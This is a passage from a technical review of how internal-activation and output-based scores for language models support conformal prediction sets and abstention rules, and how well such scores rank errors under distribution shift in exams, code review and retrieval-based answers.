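This is the amount by which the question makes the answer less surprising. The layer-wise information score is the sum over all layers.

Suppose a model has three layers and the answer is the letter B. The layers give B probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 with the question, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 without it. The logarithms of the ratios are 0, 1.10 and 1.10, so the score is their sum, 2.20. A letter that the model favors even without the question gets little credit. Making the same comparison at the final layer alone would achieve some of this correction without internal states. That would have been a useful baseline, but Yanli Wang and colleagues didn't include it.

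Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024) introduced the measure in *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency* to find questions that a given passage can't answer. They measured how much less surprising the passage made the question. On three datasets, this separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than semantic entropy did. They summed the measure over all layers because single layers gave an unstable signal.

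In a further test, the sum was right 75% of the time on SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, compared with 52% for a last-layer probe. On Natural Questions, the figures were 56% and 55%. This comparison is hard to interpret because a first-layer probe was right only 17% of the time on Natural Questions, and reversing every verdict of a two-way classifier that bad would make it right 83% of the time.

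### Half of the score is answer frequency

The raw sums depend heavily on the prompt. Kim and colleagues found averages between −4 and −5 without an instruction and slightly above zero with a yes-or-no instruction. Layerwise CP therefore rescales the sums within each question, so that the lowest among the sampled answers becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It averages the rescaled values of all samples that give the same answer, then takes the mean of that and the answer's share of the samples. With 20 samples, the calculation might look like this:

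| Answer | Samples | Sum over layers | Rescaled sum | Share of samples | Final score | Misfit (1 − score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 12 | 2.20 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| D | 6 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | −0.22 | 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

So half of this "internal" score is agreement among samples, an output-based signal. The paper has no results for the layer-wise half alone.

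Layerwise CP also takes more compute than Kim and colleagues' version, which took only 1.01 to 1.16 times the compute of a single pass. It samples 10 answers to each open-ended question, 20 to each question with four options and 50 to each question with up to ten, then scores the answers at every layer, with and without the question. For multiple choice, the sampling could take much less compute than these counts suggest, because each answer is a single letter and all 50 draws can come from one pass over the prompt. Open-ended answers can be up to 36 tokens long, and each one has to be generated.

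The printed rescaling formula also produces a low score when all samples give the same letter. The highest and lowest sums are then equal, so the formula sets the rescaled value to 0. The final score is 0.5, well below the 0.80 of answer B above, which only 60% of the samples chose. This must happen often, because the sampling keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 90% of the probability, so a model that gives one letter a probability of 90% or more will always repeat it. Unless the code treats this case separately, a rule that abstains below some score would decline many of the model's most consistent answers while accepting less consistent ones.

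### From a prediction set to an abstention rule

Layerwise CP returns every sampled answer whose misfit is at most the calibrated threshold. With a threshold of 0.62, the set in the example is {B, D}. The set is guaranteed to contain at least one acceptable answer with probability at least 1 − α, provided the calibration questions and the new ones are exchangeable. Yanli Wang and colleagues say explicitly that this guarantee doesn't hold when the subject changes. They claim only that their score ranks answers better, so that in practice the sets are smaller or miss less often.

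Exchangeability can fail even if the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports that, for eight small models, changing the sampling temperature or the numerical precision of the weights after calibration can make the guarantee unreliable.

If none of the samples is right, no threshold can put a right answer in the set, so α can't usefully go below the share of questions with no right sample. That share was 27% for Llama 3.1 8B on its worst exam subject in *SConU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which supplies the baseline for Layerwise CP. Drawing more samples wouldn't help when the 90% cut-off has already removed the right letter.

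To get an abstention rule, one could answer only when the set is small enough, as *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes. With a limit of one member, the system would answer if the set is {B} and decline if it is {B, D} or empty. But as in the earlier example with single-member sets, the guarantee says little about the errors of such a rule. *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020) points out that, once abstentions count as empty sets, the constraint limits errors and abstentions together. For the original sets, misses include all empty sets and all wrong single-member sets, so the most one can say is

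selective risk ≤ (α − share of empty sets) / (share of single-member sets).

If α is 20%, 5% of sets are empty and 50% have a single member, up to 30% of the answers given could be wrong. When there are only two possible answers, a set with both always includes the correct one, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) derives the error rate of single-member sets. With more options, larger sets can also leave out the correct answer, so the formula gives only an upper limit on that error rate.

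A prediction set with a single answer isn't necessarily safe. On medical exam questions with α at 34%, Zhiyuan Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B's single-answer sets missed the right answer 34% of the time and its two-answer sets 28%. Two-answer sets miss less often partly because they have more chances to include the right answer, but an abstention rule would answer only the questions with single-answer sets.

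Bounding the selective risk takes a second calibration step. The operator would first choose α and the set threshold on one set of labelled questions. They would then run the single-member rule on a second labelled set, drawn from the same source as the future questions, and compute the Clopper–Pearson limit on the error rate among the questions it answers.

A simpler method is to drop the prediction sets and put a threshold directly on the returned answer's score. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) does this with output signals and a Clopper–Pearson limit. It labels each calibration question by whether the returned answer is wrong, because selective risk depends on those errors. Split conformal prediction instead needs the misfit of a right answer. Layerwise scores could be used in the same procedure once the problem with unanimous samples is fixed, but nobody seems to have tried it.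 The Layerwise CP results include neither selective risk nor the share of questions answered, so it's unknown how much coverage the score would give.

### Calibrating on psychology and testing on mathematics

The main experiment uses MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in 14 subjects, most with ten answer options. It follows a design from SConU, which takes up to 500 questions per subject, calibrates on one subject and tests on another. The models must answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning, even in mathematics and physics. Models that reason before answering may fail in different ways.

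The SConU experiments show that a conformal threshold calibrated on one subject can fail badly on another. With Llama 3.1 8B, α at 28% and a threshold calibrated on psychology, 83% of the sets for mathematics questions missed the right answer. The model does well on psychology, so right answers there get most of the samples and the threshold is strict. In mathematics the samples are spread over more answers, and often none passes. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, had the same problem. When it was calibrated on biology with α at 20%, 56% of its sets for chemistry questions missed the right answer.

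SConU deals with the problem by declining questions that look unusual. For each new question it computes

p = (1 + number of calibration questions at least as uncertain) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of calibration questions and uncertainty is the entropy over the answer options. It declines if p is at most a chosen level, which the experiments set equal to α. This cut the miss rate on mathematics from 83% to 15%. A stricter version, SConU-Pro, counts only calibration questions whose own sets contain the right answer. With calibration on psychology or biology, this version left only single-member sets, and most of the other subjects had no misses at all. With calibration on other subjects, the sets became much smaller.

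SConU is thus itself an abstention rule, and it declines many questions. At a level of 28%, the basic filter declines roughly the most uncertain 28% of questions even when the subject hasn't changed, and SConU-Pro declines at least as many. The results cover only the questions that pass and don't include the share declined. The filter also can't catch confident errors, because it uses only uncertainty.

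Yanli Wang and colleagues compared Layerwise CP with SConU-Pro on five models. The miss rate is the share of sets that contain no right answer. The last two columns show the highest miss rate in any group when questions are grouped by set size.

| Model | Miss rate, SConU-Pro | Miss rate, Layerwise | Set size, SConU-Pro | Set size, Layerwise | Worst group, SConU-Pro | Worst group, Layerwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
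| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.3% | 12.8% | 2.31 | 1.91 | 22.1% | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 2.18 | 1.82 | 21.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.6% | 11.0% | 2.03 | 1.68 | 20.3% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | 11.4% | 2.10 | 1.74 | 20.8% | 18.3% |
| Vicuna-13B | 14.8% | 12.3% | 2.24 | 1.87 | 21.8% | 22.1% |
| Average | 14.4% | 11.9% | 2.172 | 1.804 | 21.3% | 19.4% |

Layerwise CP had a lower miss rate and smaller sets for every model. Set sizes shrank most on hard transfers involving mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering. Only Vicuna-13B's worst-group result got slightly worse.

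We can't tell whether these sets met their target, because the paper doesn't state α for this comparison. It uses 30% for its other comparisons with SConU-Pro, and a figure on the cross-subject experiment covers 10%, 20% and 30%. Both methods' miss rates lie between 11% and 15.3% for all five models, so both missed the target on every model if α was 10%, and both met it on average if α was 20% or 30%. In either case, switching to the layer-wise score didn't change whether the target was met. At the two looser targets, the benefit would mainly be the smaller sets, because the user had already accepted a higher miss rate than either method produced.

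An average over the 182 ordered pairs of 14 subjects can also hide large failures, because pairs with overcautious sets can offset pairs whose sets miss far too often. Heat maps show lower miss rates for most pairs, but the paper doesn't report how many exceeded α. Someone who calibrates on one subject and deploys on another gets that pair's miss rate, not the average. Methods that try to repair the guarantee need some information about how the questions have changed, and Layerwise CP doesn't use any.

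The baseline is puzzling too. SConU-Pro's sets average more than two members here, while the original study reported single-member sets after filtering when it calibrated on psychology or biology. The other calibration subjects or a stricter α could explain some of the difference. Or the filter may have been switched off, since Yanli Wang and colleagues say they kept the conformal procedure fixed and changed only the score. In that case, the baseline probably uses answer frequency alone. The comparison would then be a fair test of adding layer-wise information to frequency, but it wouldn't show that Layerwise CP beats a method that declines unusual questions.

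### Gains without a change of subject

If internal scores are especially robust to a change of subject, their advantage should be smaller when calibration and test questions come from the same dataset. The next table gives the same-dataset results at α = 30%, with SConU-Pro first and Layerwise CP second in each cell.

| Dataset | Model | Miss rate | Set size | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 23.2% / 22.6% | 1.70 / 1.63 | 31.3% / 30.8% |
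| MedMCQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 22.7% / 22.1% | 1.64 / 1.58 | 30.9% / 31.1% |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 21.5% / 19.2% | 2.30 / 1.98 | 32.9% / 30.1% |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9% / 18.7% | 2.24 / 1.92 | 32.1% / 29.5% |
| CoQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 22.3% / 22.6% | 2.42 / 2.09 | 33.8% / 34.0% |
| CoQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0% / 22.1% | 2.36 / 2.03 | 33.3% / 33.6% |

All the miss rates are below 30%, consistent with the guarantee, which holds on average. On CoQA, Layerwise CP didn't lower the miss rate for either model, and its worst group was slightly worse. On MedMCQA, Llama's worst group was also slightly worse.

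The set sizes only partly support the claim about robustness. Layerwise CP reduced them by about 4% on MedMCQA and 17% on the cross-subject MMLU-Pro questions, which is consistent with the claim. But it also reduced them by about 14% on TriviaQA and CoQA, where the subject didn't change. The larger reduction on MMLU-Pro might therefore come from the questions, which have up to ten options instead of MedMCQA's four. A direct test would run both scores on MMLU-Pro with calibration and test questions from the same subject. For that setting, the paper reports Layerwise CP's miss rates, which averaged 8.7%, 16.9% and 23.7% at targets of 10%, 20% and 30%, but no set sizes or baseline results.

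## Whether probes still rank errors in new code and documents

An abstention rule can do worse on new questions even if it was calibrated correctly. The threshold may let through more errors than before while the score still ranks answers well, or the score may stop ranking them well. Fresh labels can correct the threshold, but no threshold helps if the score no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. A partial loss of this separation also matters, because in Balaji's simulations a weaker score kept coverage low even with thousands of calibration problems.

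### Two things to predict about a program

The most detailed test of ranking under distribution shift uses code. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) compares six predictors on two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote ten solutions to every programming problem, then reviewed them one at a time, answering Yes or No to whether each was correct. Running the solutions against tests showed which were correct.

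A predictor can target either program correctness, meaning that the program passes its tests, or verdict correctness, meaning that the model's review accepts a passing program or rejects a failing one. If a program fails and the model answers No, the program is wrong but the verdict is right. A rule for withholding doubtful programs therefore needs predictions of program correctness, while a rule for ignoring doubtful reviews needs predictions of verdict correctness.

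Both models were mediocre at reviewing programs. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the acceptance rate on passing programs and the rejection rate on failing ones, was between 57% and 74%. Guessing gives 50%. gpt-oss normally reasons before it answers, but Campos and colleagues made it answer directly. On a sample of 498 programs, reasoning raised its balanced accuracy from 62% to 68% and used about 1,100 tokens per program.

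The simplest predictor is confidence, the probability the model assigns to its Yes or No answer. An ordinary probe applies logistic regression to the activation at the last token of the review prompt. A third method, LAT, finds the direction in which passing and failing solutions to the same problem differ most, and predicts only program correctness. EigenScore measures how widely the hidden states of several solutions spread, so it gives each problem a single score and can't rank the solutions to that problem. The remaining two predictors use interventions on the model.

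### Finding the part of an activation that controls the verdict

An ordinary probe can use anything in the activations that correlates with right answers in its training data. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) proposed reading only the part of the activations that the model uses to produce its answer. They reasoned that this part should keep its meaning when irrelevant details change.

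To find it, one runs the model on two programs, which Campos and colleagues call the base and the source. At a chosen layer, one copies part of the source's activation into the base's run and lets the later layers continue. If the model now gives the source's verdict on the base program, the copied part controls the verdict. With h_b and h_s for the two activations, the altered activation is

h_b + RRᵀ(h_s − h_b).

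The columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace to be copied. For example, if the base activation is (3, 1), the source activation is (−2, 5), and the subspace is the first axis, then the altered activation is (−2, 1). Its first number comes from the source and its second from the base.

In a real model, no single number holds the verdict, so a training procedure called distributed alignment search finds R. It adjusts the directions until copying flips the verdict when base and source have different verdicts and leaves it unchanged when they agree. Campos and colleagues used six directions and trained only on programs the model reviewed correctly.

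The value probe is a logistic regression on the six coordinates of an activation in this subspace. It estimates p, the probability that the verdict is Yes, and its score is the distance between p and ½. A p of 0.95 or 0.05 gives a score of 0.45, and a p of 0.60 gives 0.10. The score measures how clearly the activation encodes a verdict. The probe is trained only on correct verdicts, so it cannot learn to give a clear but wrong verdict a lower score.

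The other method, counterfactual simulation, copies a program's six coordinates into runs on 16 fixed programs and measures how consistently those runs then produce that program's verdict. This takes 16 extra passes through the model for each program.

### Verdicts in a new programming language

For the language test, Campos and colleagues used 454 competitive-programming problems from LiveCodeBench that exist in Python, C++ and Java. They trained each predictor on problems in one language and tested it on different problems in another. For the benchmark test, they trained on LiveCodeBench and tested on BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that call software libraries, and also did the reverse. The table gives AUROCs for verdict correctness, with Qwen3-Coder first and gpt-oss second in each cell.

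| Predictor | Same language | New language | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 / 0.542 | 0.643 / 0.536 | 0.552 / 0.598 | 0.669 / 0.544 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.761 / 0.774 | 0.668 / 0.668 | 0.480 / 0.478 | 0.516 / 0.476 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 / 0.808 | 0.728 / 0.691 | 0.453 / 0.572 | 0.680 / 0.556 |
| Value probe | 0.758 / 0.713 | 0.728 / 0.646 | 0.485 / 0.599 | 0.695 / 0.605 |

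On Qwen3-Coder, the ordinary probe and the value probe performed equally well in the programming language they were trained on. In a new language, the ordinary probe's score fell by 0.093 and the value probe's by only 0.031, leaving the value probe 0.09 ahead of confidence. The value probe also beat the better of confidence and the ordinary probe by an average of 0.042 (95% margin 0.021), and it led in five of the six language pairs. The ordinary probe did particularly badly when trained on Python, scoring below confidence in both other languages.

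Confidence appears unaffected by the change of language, but this is almost guaranteed because its only adjustable part is a temperature. Both columns therefore average nearly the same scores over the same three languages. Confidence's average score of 0.64 is low, which matters more than how little it changes.

The value probe no longer outperformed the ordinary probe on gpt-oss, and scored 0.022 lower in a new language. Counterfactual simulation did slightly better than the ordinary probe, but its results varied so much between splits of the data that the difference wasn't significant. All three internal methods still outperformed confidence by at least 0.11, because gpt-oss's confidence was barely better than chance.

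In further tests on Qwen3-Coder, value probes on the learned subspaces had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.75 in a new language, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 on random subspaces of the same size. The small number of dimensions therefore doesn't explain the robustness. The value probe, which needs only a single pass, also did as well as counterfactual simulation, so the interventions aren't needed at prediction time.

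However, a subspace can control the model's verdict while holding little information about whether that verdict is right. In some layers of gpt-oss, copying the subspace produced the intended verdict 91% to 95% of the time, but the value probe's AUROC in a new language was only 0.52 to 0.58. In two earlier layers, where copying worked little more than half the time, the AUROC was 0.56 to 0.68. Anyone applying this method therefore needs labelled examples to choose the layer.

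### Verdicts on a new benchmark

No method predicted verdicts reliably after a change of benchmark. For Qwen3-Coder, every predictor trained on LiveCodeBench scored slightly below chance on BigCodeBench. In the other direction, the value probe scored 0.695, close to the 0.669 scored by confidence.

The acceptance rates suggest that the ordinary probe may have collapsed on gpt-oss partly because it was tracking whether the model answered Yes or No. In one of the three data splits, gpt-oss accepted only 45% of its LiveCodeBench programs, although 80% passed their tests. Together with its balanced accuracy, these figures imply that about 89% of its Yes answers were right, but only about 27% of its No answers. A rule that predicts every Yes is right and every No is wrong would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.81 on those programs, compared with 0.83 for the ordinary probe. On BigCodeBench,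 where 46% of programs passed, the same rule would have an AUROC of about 0.47, and the transferred probe had 0.48.

The probe may thus have learned little more than which verdict the model gave. Across the three languages, trusting every Yes would give gpt-oss an average AUROC of about 0.70, at least as good as any of the predictors in a new language. Campos and colleagues didn't test this rule, which would have been a useful baseline. The value probe can rely less on the same pattern because its score treats a clear Yes and a clear No alike, which may partly explain why it held up better on Qwen3-Coder.

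### Recognising hard problems

Program correctness was easier to predict. The next table has the same layout as the last.

| Predictor | Same language | New language | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.759 / 0.696 | 0.755 / 0.691 | 0.650 / 0.648 | 0.815 / 0.721 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.878 / 0.859 | 0.790 / 0.693 | 0.656 / 0.575 | 0.697 / 0.690 |
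| LAT | 0.807 / 0.760 | 0.799 / 0.666 | 0.580 / 0.618 | 0.731 / 0.676 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.848 / 0.820 | 0.806 / 0.710 | 0.644 / 0.647 | 0.813 / 0.724 |
| Value probe | 0.861 / 0.846 | 0.810 / 0.666 | 0.642 / 0.638 | 0.815 / 0.712 |

In a new language, the internal methods beat confidence by about 0.04 to 0.05 on Qwen3-Coder but did not beat it significantly on gpt-oss. The subspace did no better than the best of the other methods. After a change of benchmark, no trained predictor beat confidence by more than 0.006, and repeating the same run on another machine could change a result by 0.02, so someone moving to a new benchmark would have gained nothing from the labels and the training. Campos and colleagues conclude that program correctness transfers between benchmarks, which is true of the AUROCs but not of the advantage over confidence.

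Most of the success came from recognising problems that the model tends to fail. For example, suppose a model succeeds in nine of ten attempts at one problem and one of ten at another. A score that gives 0.9 to every attempt at the first problem and 0.1 to every attempt at the second has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 programs. Within each problem, passing and failing programs get the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5.

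When Campos and colleagues compared only solutions to the same problem, AUROCs in a new language were 0.58 to 0.64 for all methods and both models, down from 0.67 to 0.81 over all programs. They also trained a probe on the last token of the problem, before the model had written any code. On Qwen3-Coder, this probe's AUROC in the same language was 0.891, slightly above the 0.886 for a probe on the program itself. In a new language, the problem probe's AUROC was 0.755 and the program probe's was 0.779. On gpt-oss, the problem alone was less informative.

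An abstention rule can use problem difficulty, since declining hard problems removes errors. But a system that writes several programs and keeps the best one must compare programs for the same problem, and every predictor was weak at that. The language test is also a fairly mild shift for a difficulty detector, because the problems come from the same source in all three languages.

Measuring agreement among samples didn't solve this. EigenScore, which compares only the samples' hidden states, was close to chance (0.504) at predicting whether Qwen3-Coder would solve a LiveCodeBench problem in at least half of its attempts, while average confidence reached 0.877. For gpt-oss, EigenScore reached 0.660 and average confidence 0.698. A method that checks whether the sampled programs produce the same outputs might do much better.

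### Detectors for answers based on documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system finds relevant documents and prompts the model to answer from them. A hallucination in this setting is a statement that the documents don't support. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines detectors trained on RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which people marked the unsupported passages.

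RAGTruth combines question answering, news summaries and descriptions of businesses written from structured data. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of the business descriptions, 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. A rule that flags every business description and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71, and Azaria and Mitchell's classifier had 0.70. ReDeEP, a leading method that compares the model's use of the documents with the influence of its MLPs, had 0.73 to 0.75. Within single tasks, ReDeEP's AUROC was 0.64 for answers, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for business descriptions.

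A probe can easily learn this rule. The prompts for business descriptions contain JSON data, and a linear probe on the last layer identified those prompts perfectly. Learning such a rule is called shortcut learning, in which a classifier relies on a feature that correlates with the label in its training data and fails when that correlation no longer holds.

The researchers then tested the detectors on SQuAD, where another language model graded the answers. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 2 7B.

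| Detector | Trained and tested on RAGTruth | Trained on RAGTruth, tested on SQuAD | Trained and tested on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Random forest on activations | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.75 | 0.55 | – |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

In the reverse direction, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.45 and the random forest 0.48. Results were similar for Llama 3 8B, where both classifiers had 0.50 on SQuAD after training on RAGTruth. When trained on one of the three RAGTruth tasks and tested on another, the linear probe for Llama 2 had 0.45 to 0.56. Its AUROC within a task was only 0.56 to 0.60 at the layer used for this comparison.

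Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that detectors of this kind don't work outside their training distribution, but two details weaken the evidence. ReDeEP did no better on SQuAD when tuned on SQuAD, so transfer doesn't explain its poor result there. For the linear probe and the random forest, the reported AUROC nearly equals the recall in most results. This happens when AUROC is computed from yes-or-no verdicts instead of the underlying scores, and recall is averaged over the two classes.

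If the researchers computed the AUROCs that way, a badly placed threshold could produce a value near 0.5 even if the ranking had survived. The linear probe's F1 of 0.33 on SQuAD fits this explanation, since a classifier that puts nearly everything in one class scores about that on balanced data. The AUROC of 0.55 for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier seems to come from actual scores, which suggests that some ranking was lost. The experiment still shows that one can't move such a detector to a new dataset unchanged, but it is weaker evidence that new labels and a new threshold wouldn't help.

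### Shortcuts inside the language model

The probe learned the JSON shortcut, so a score that doesn't use a probe, such as token probability, could still work. But the language model can also learn a shortcut. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* with profiles of 20,000 fictional people. A person's surname determined attributes such as birthplace with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. They trained small language models on half of the profiles, then asked for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training data and of invented people whose names differed from theirs only in the middle name.

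The detectors had to tell answers about real entries from answers about invented ones. Some did well when surnames carried no information. Linear probes and output-based scores, such as perplexity and the entropy of the token probabilities, got worse as ρ rose, and most methods failed at ρ = 0.9. A model that has learned to infer a birthplace from a surname answers confidently whether the entry is real or invented, so there is little difference for either kind of detector to pick up. Training models to refuse questions about unknown people also became less effective as ρ rose, and models with a billion parameters did no better than smaller ones.

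Every answer about an invented person counts as a hallucination in this setup, because there is no true answer. The setup therefore tests whether a detector notices unfamiliar people, which is narrower than finding wrong answers. But Shaowen Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers. They measured how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. For gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, all detectors, including the probe, did worse when this overlap was higher, and most were barely above chance on the fifth of questions with the most overlap.

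One question asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, which often appears alongside the phrase "computer scientist", but the correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Replacing a probe with semantic entropy is unlikely to catch such errors, because agreement among samples also rose when the answer and the question's wording often appeared together, even for GPT-5. If such questions are more common among users' questions than in the calibration set, both probes and semantic entropy rank errors less accurately.

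Comparing a probe with a classifier that uses only superficial features can reveal some of the probe's shortcuts. On long mathematical reasoning, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* reports an AUROC of 0.81 for a correctness probe and 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier that uses eleven text features, such as the number of sentences. The text features alone therefore achieved most of the probe's performance, although adding the probe's score to them still improved the results.

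### Errors point in different directions

Failed transfer can also be described geometrically, as a difference in direction between datasets. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) computes the difference between the average activations of hallucinated and factual texts on each of three datasets, then compares the directions of these differences. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular, in which case moving along one doesn't change the score on the other. The cosine averaged about 0.12 between datasets, compared with 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories.

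They interpret this as evidence that different kinds of hallucination leave different traces, and that dataset quirks aren't the main cause. The comparison can't settle this, because the two halves of TruthfulQA share a format as well as a kind of error, so a formatting quirk would also give a high cosine within the dataset and a low one between datasets.

After adaptation with 500 labelled examples from the new dataset, probes for Mistral 7B averaged an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.93 for probes trained on that dataset. Most of the loss remained, although Lee, Seo and Lim call this a rapid recovery.

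Probe performance also depends on the source of the text. Their main experiments use factual and hallucinated texts supplied by the datasets. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.943 on the supplied texts, but a direction derived from such texts had an AUROC of 0.477, close to chance, on answers the model had written itself. A probe meant for abstention should therefore be trained on the model's own answers.

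### Where the ranking survived

Other studies report much better transfer. A probe that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia ranked questions about cities and birth years well. Huang and colleagues tested their causal methods on five tasks. One method, counterfactual simulation, improved the average AUROC under shift by 13.84% over earlier methods. The shifts changed background details or input values but kept the task the same. In one task, for example, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two amounts, and the shifted version replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign. Huang and colleagues also chose tasks for which researchers had already worked out at least part of the model's procedure. A change of programming language resembles these shifts more than a change of benchmark does, which is consistent with the pattern on Qwen3-Coder.

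*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports the most encouraging results for documents. Its probe uses the activations of a separate model, the observer, as that model processes the documents, the question and the finished response. The probe therefore also works for commercial models whose weights are secret. Updating the model that writes the responses changes only the text, not the activation space on which the probe was trained. Leaving one of six response-writing models out of the training data lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02.

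Probes trained on 15,090 labelled RAGTruth responses had AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 across four observers. Differences between tasks inflate these figures somewhat, but the best probe still averaged 0.859 when Rathmayr and colleagues scored each task separately, so it did much more than recognise JSON. In cross-validation on 5,000 responses, averaging the activations over the whole response gave AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.80, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 for the second-last token alone.

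Without further training, the probes had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering in another dataset, HaluEval. Their AUROCs were lower on its dialogues (0.68 to 0.80) and summaries (0.64 to 0.70). The training data, RAGTruth, contains no dialogues, but it does contain summaries, on which the same probes had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.84. Training on the same kind of task was therefore not enough for the probes to rank errors as well in a new dataset.

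The threshold was less stable than the ranking. On RAGTruth as a whole, where 35% of responses contain hallucinations, the default threshold of 0.5 was close to optimal. For responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, about 10% of which contain hallucinations, the probe's F1 at that threshold fell to about 0.40, although its AUROC stayed above 0.8.

Some of that drop occurs because F1 falls when fewer responses are hallucinated, even if the detector's error rates stay the same. A detector that catches 80% of hallucinated responses and wrongly flags 15% of the others has an F1 of 0.77 when 35% of responses are hallucinated and 0.51 when 10% are. Rathmayr and colleagues report that the default threshold was even further off on HaluEval, though they give no figures, and they advise users to set their own threshold when the hallucination rate differs.

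## A mathematics certificate used on new tasks and on selected answers

Balaji tested the GSM8K certificates on other reasoning tasks, and also when the score was used to pick the best of many solutions.

### From school mathematics to science and logic

Balaji kept the scores and thresholds from GSM8K fixed and applied them to the same models' answers on ARC-Challenge (school science), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several steps of inference), CommonsenseQA and a set of logic puzzles. Balaji tested each of the seven models on three or four of these datasets, using three signals (confidence, the Jacobian lens and the probe), for a total of 72 cases. The target was always the model's base error on GSM8K.

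In 45 of the 72 cases, the model's base error on the new test was above the target. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of those 45, by up to 28 percentage points, and in none of the other 27. Accepting every answer would have exceeded the target in the same 45 cases and no others, so the certified thresholds changed whether the target was met in only five cases. In two of those five, they accepted almost no answers.

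On the new tasks, accepted answers had a median error rate of 0.94 times the task's base error. For the probe alone, the ratio was about 0.95, calculated from rounded figures, compared with about 0.68 times the target on GSM8K. The probe still accepted more answers than confidence did (32% against 17% on average), but those answers were hardly more likely to be correct than the model's average answer.

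Suppose an operator certifies Qwen2.5-7B with the probe for an error rate of 22% and then sends it logic puzzles. The model gets 41% of these wrong, and the answers that the probe accepted were wrong 40% of the time. If the threshold accepts 600 of 1,000 answers, about 240 of them are wrong, compared with 132 at the certified rate, and about 230 right answers are withheld. Accepting 600 answers at random would let through about 246 wrong ones. According to Kotte's formula, a score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one could have met the target by declining only 24% of the puzzles. The operator cannot detect any of this without labels for the new puzzles.

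Harder questions and weaker ranking both contributed, and Balaji's figures allow a rough estimate of each effect. Qwen3.5-4B got 16% of GSM8K problems wrong, and the probe's threshold cut the error rate to about 9%, roughly halving the ratio of wrong to right answers. The model got 33% of StrategyQA wrong. If the threshold had halved the ratio there too, the error rate would have been about 20%, already above the 16% target. The actual rate was 29%, so the weaker ranking added about nine points. For Qwen2.5-7B on the logic puzzles, the same calculation gives about 36%, so the higher base error explains most of the excess there.

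The 72 cases come from only seven models, so they are far from independent. The target was also the loosest of those Balaji sets as a fraction of the base error, and stricter thresholds might have kept more of their effect.

Salem and colleagues saw similar failures with an output signal (the probability of the chosen option) and a target error rate of 10%. They calibrated on equal shares of easy, medium and hard science questions, then tested on a mix in which half were hard. The error rate exceeded the target in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 11% and 9% when the mix stayed the same. They had defined difficulty by the same score that the threshold used, so the failures could have been an artifact of that definition. But when they defined difficulty by another model's score, the error rate still exceeded the target in 31% of trials for Qwen and 36% for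 Llama.

When the new questions are easier, the model instead abstains more than it needs to. Llama answered 70% of ARC-Challenge questions with a threshold calibrated on ARC-Challenge, but only 29% with one calibrated on MMLU-Pro. Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B answered none.

Even a new prompt can break the guarantee. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step but kept the old threshold, the error rate among its answers rose from 7% to 20%. The main reason must be that answers with the same level of confidence were now wrong more often. Salem and colleagues attribute the rise to greater uncertainty, which they say made the threshold too lenient, but greater uncertainty alone would make a fixed threshold stricter, and the model did answer fewer questions (67%, down from 87%). Recalibrating the threshold on answers to the new prompt brought the error rate back down to 7%, but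 the model then answered only 36% of questions.

### Keeping the highest-scoring solution

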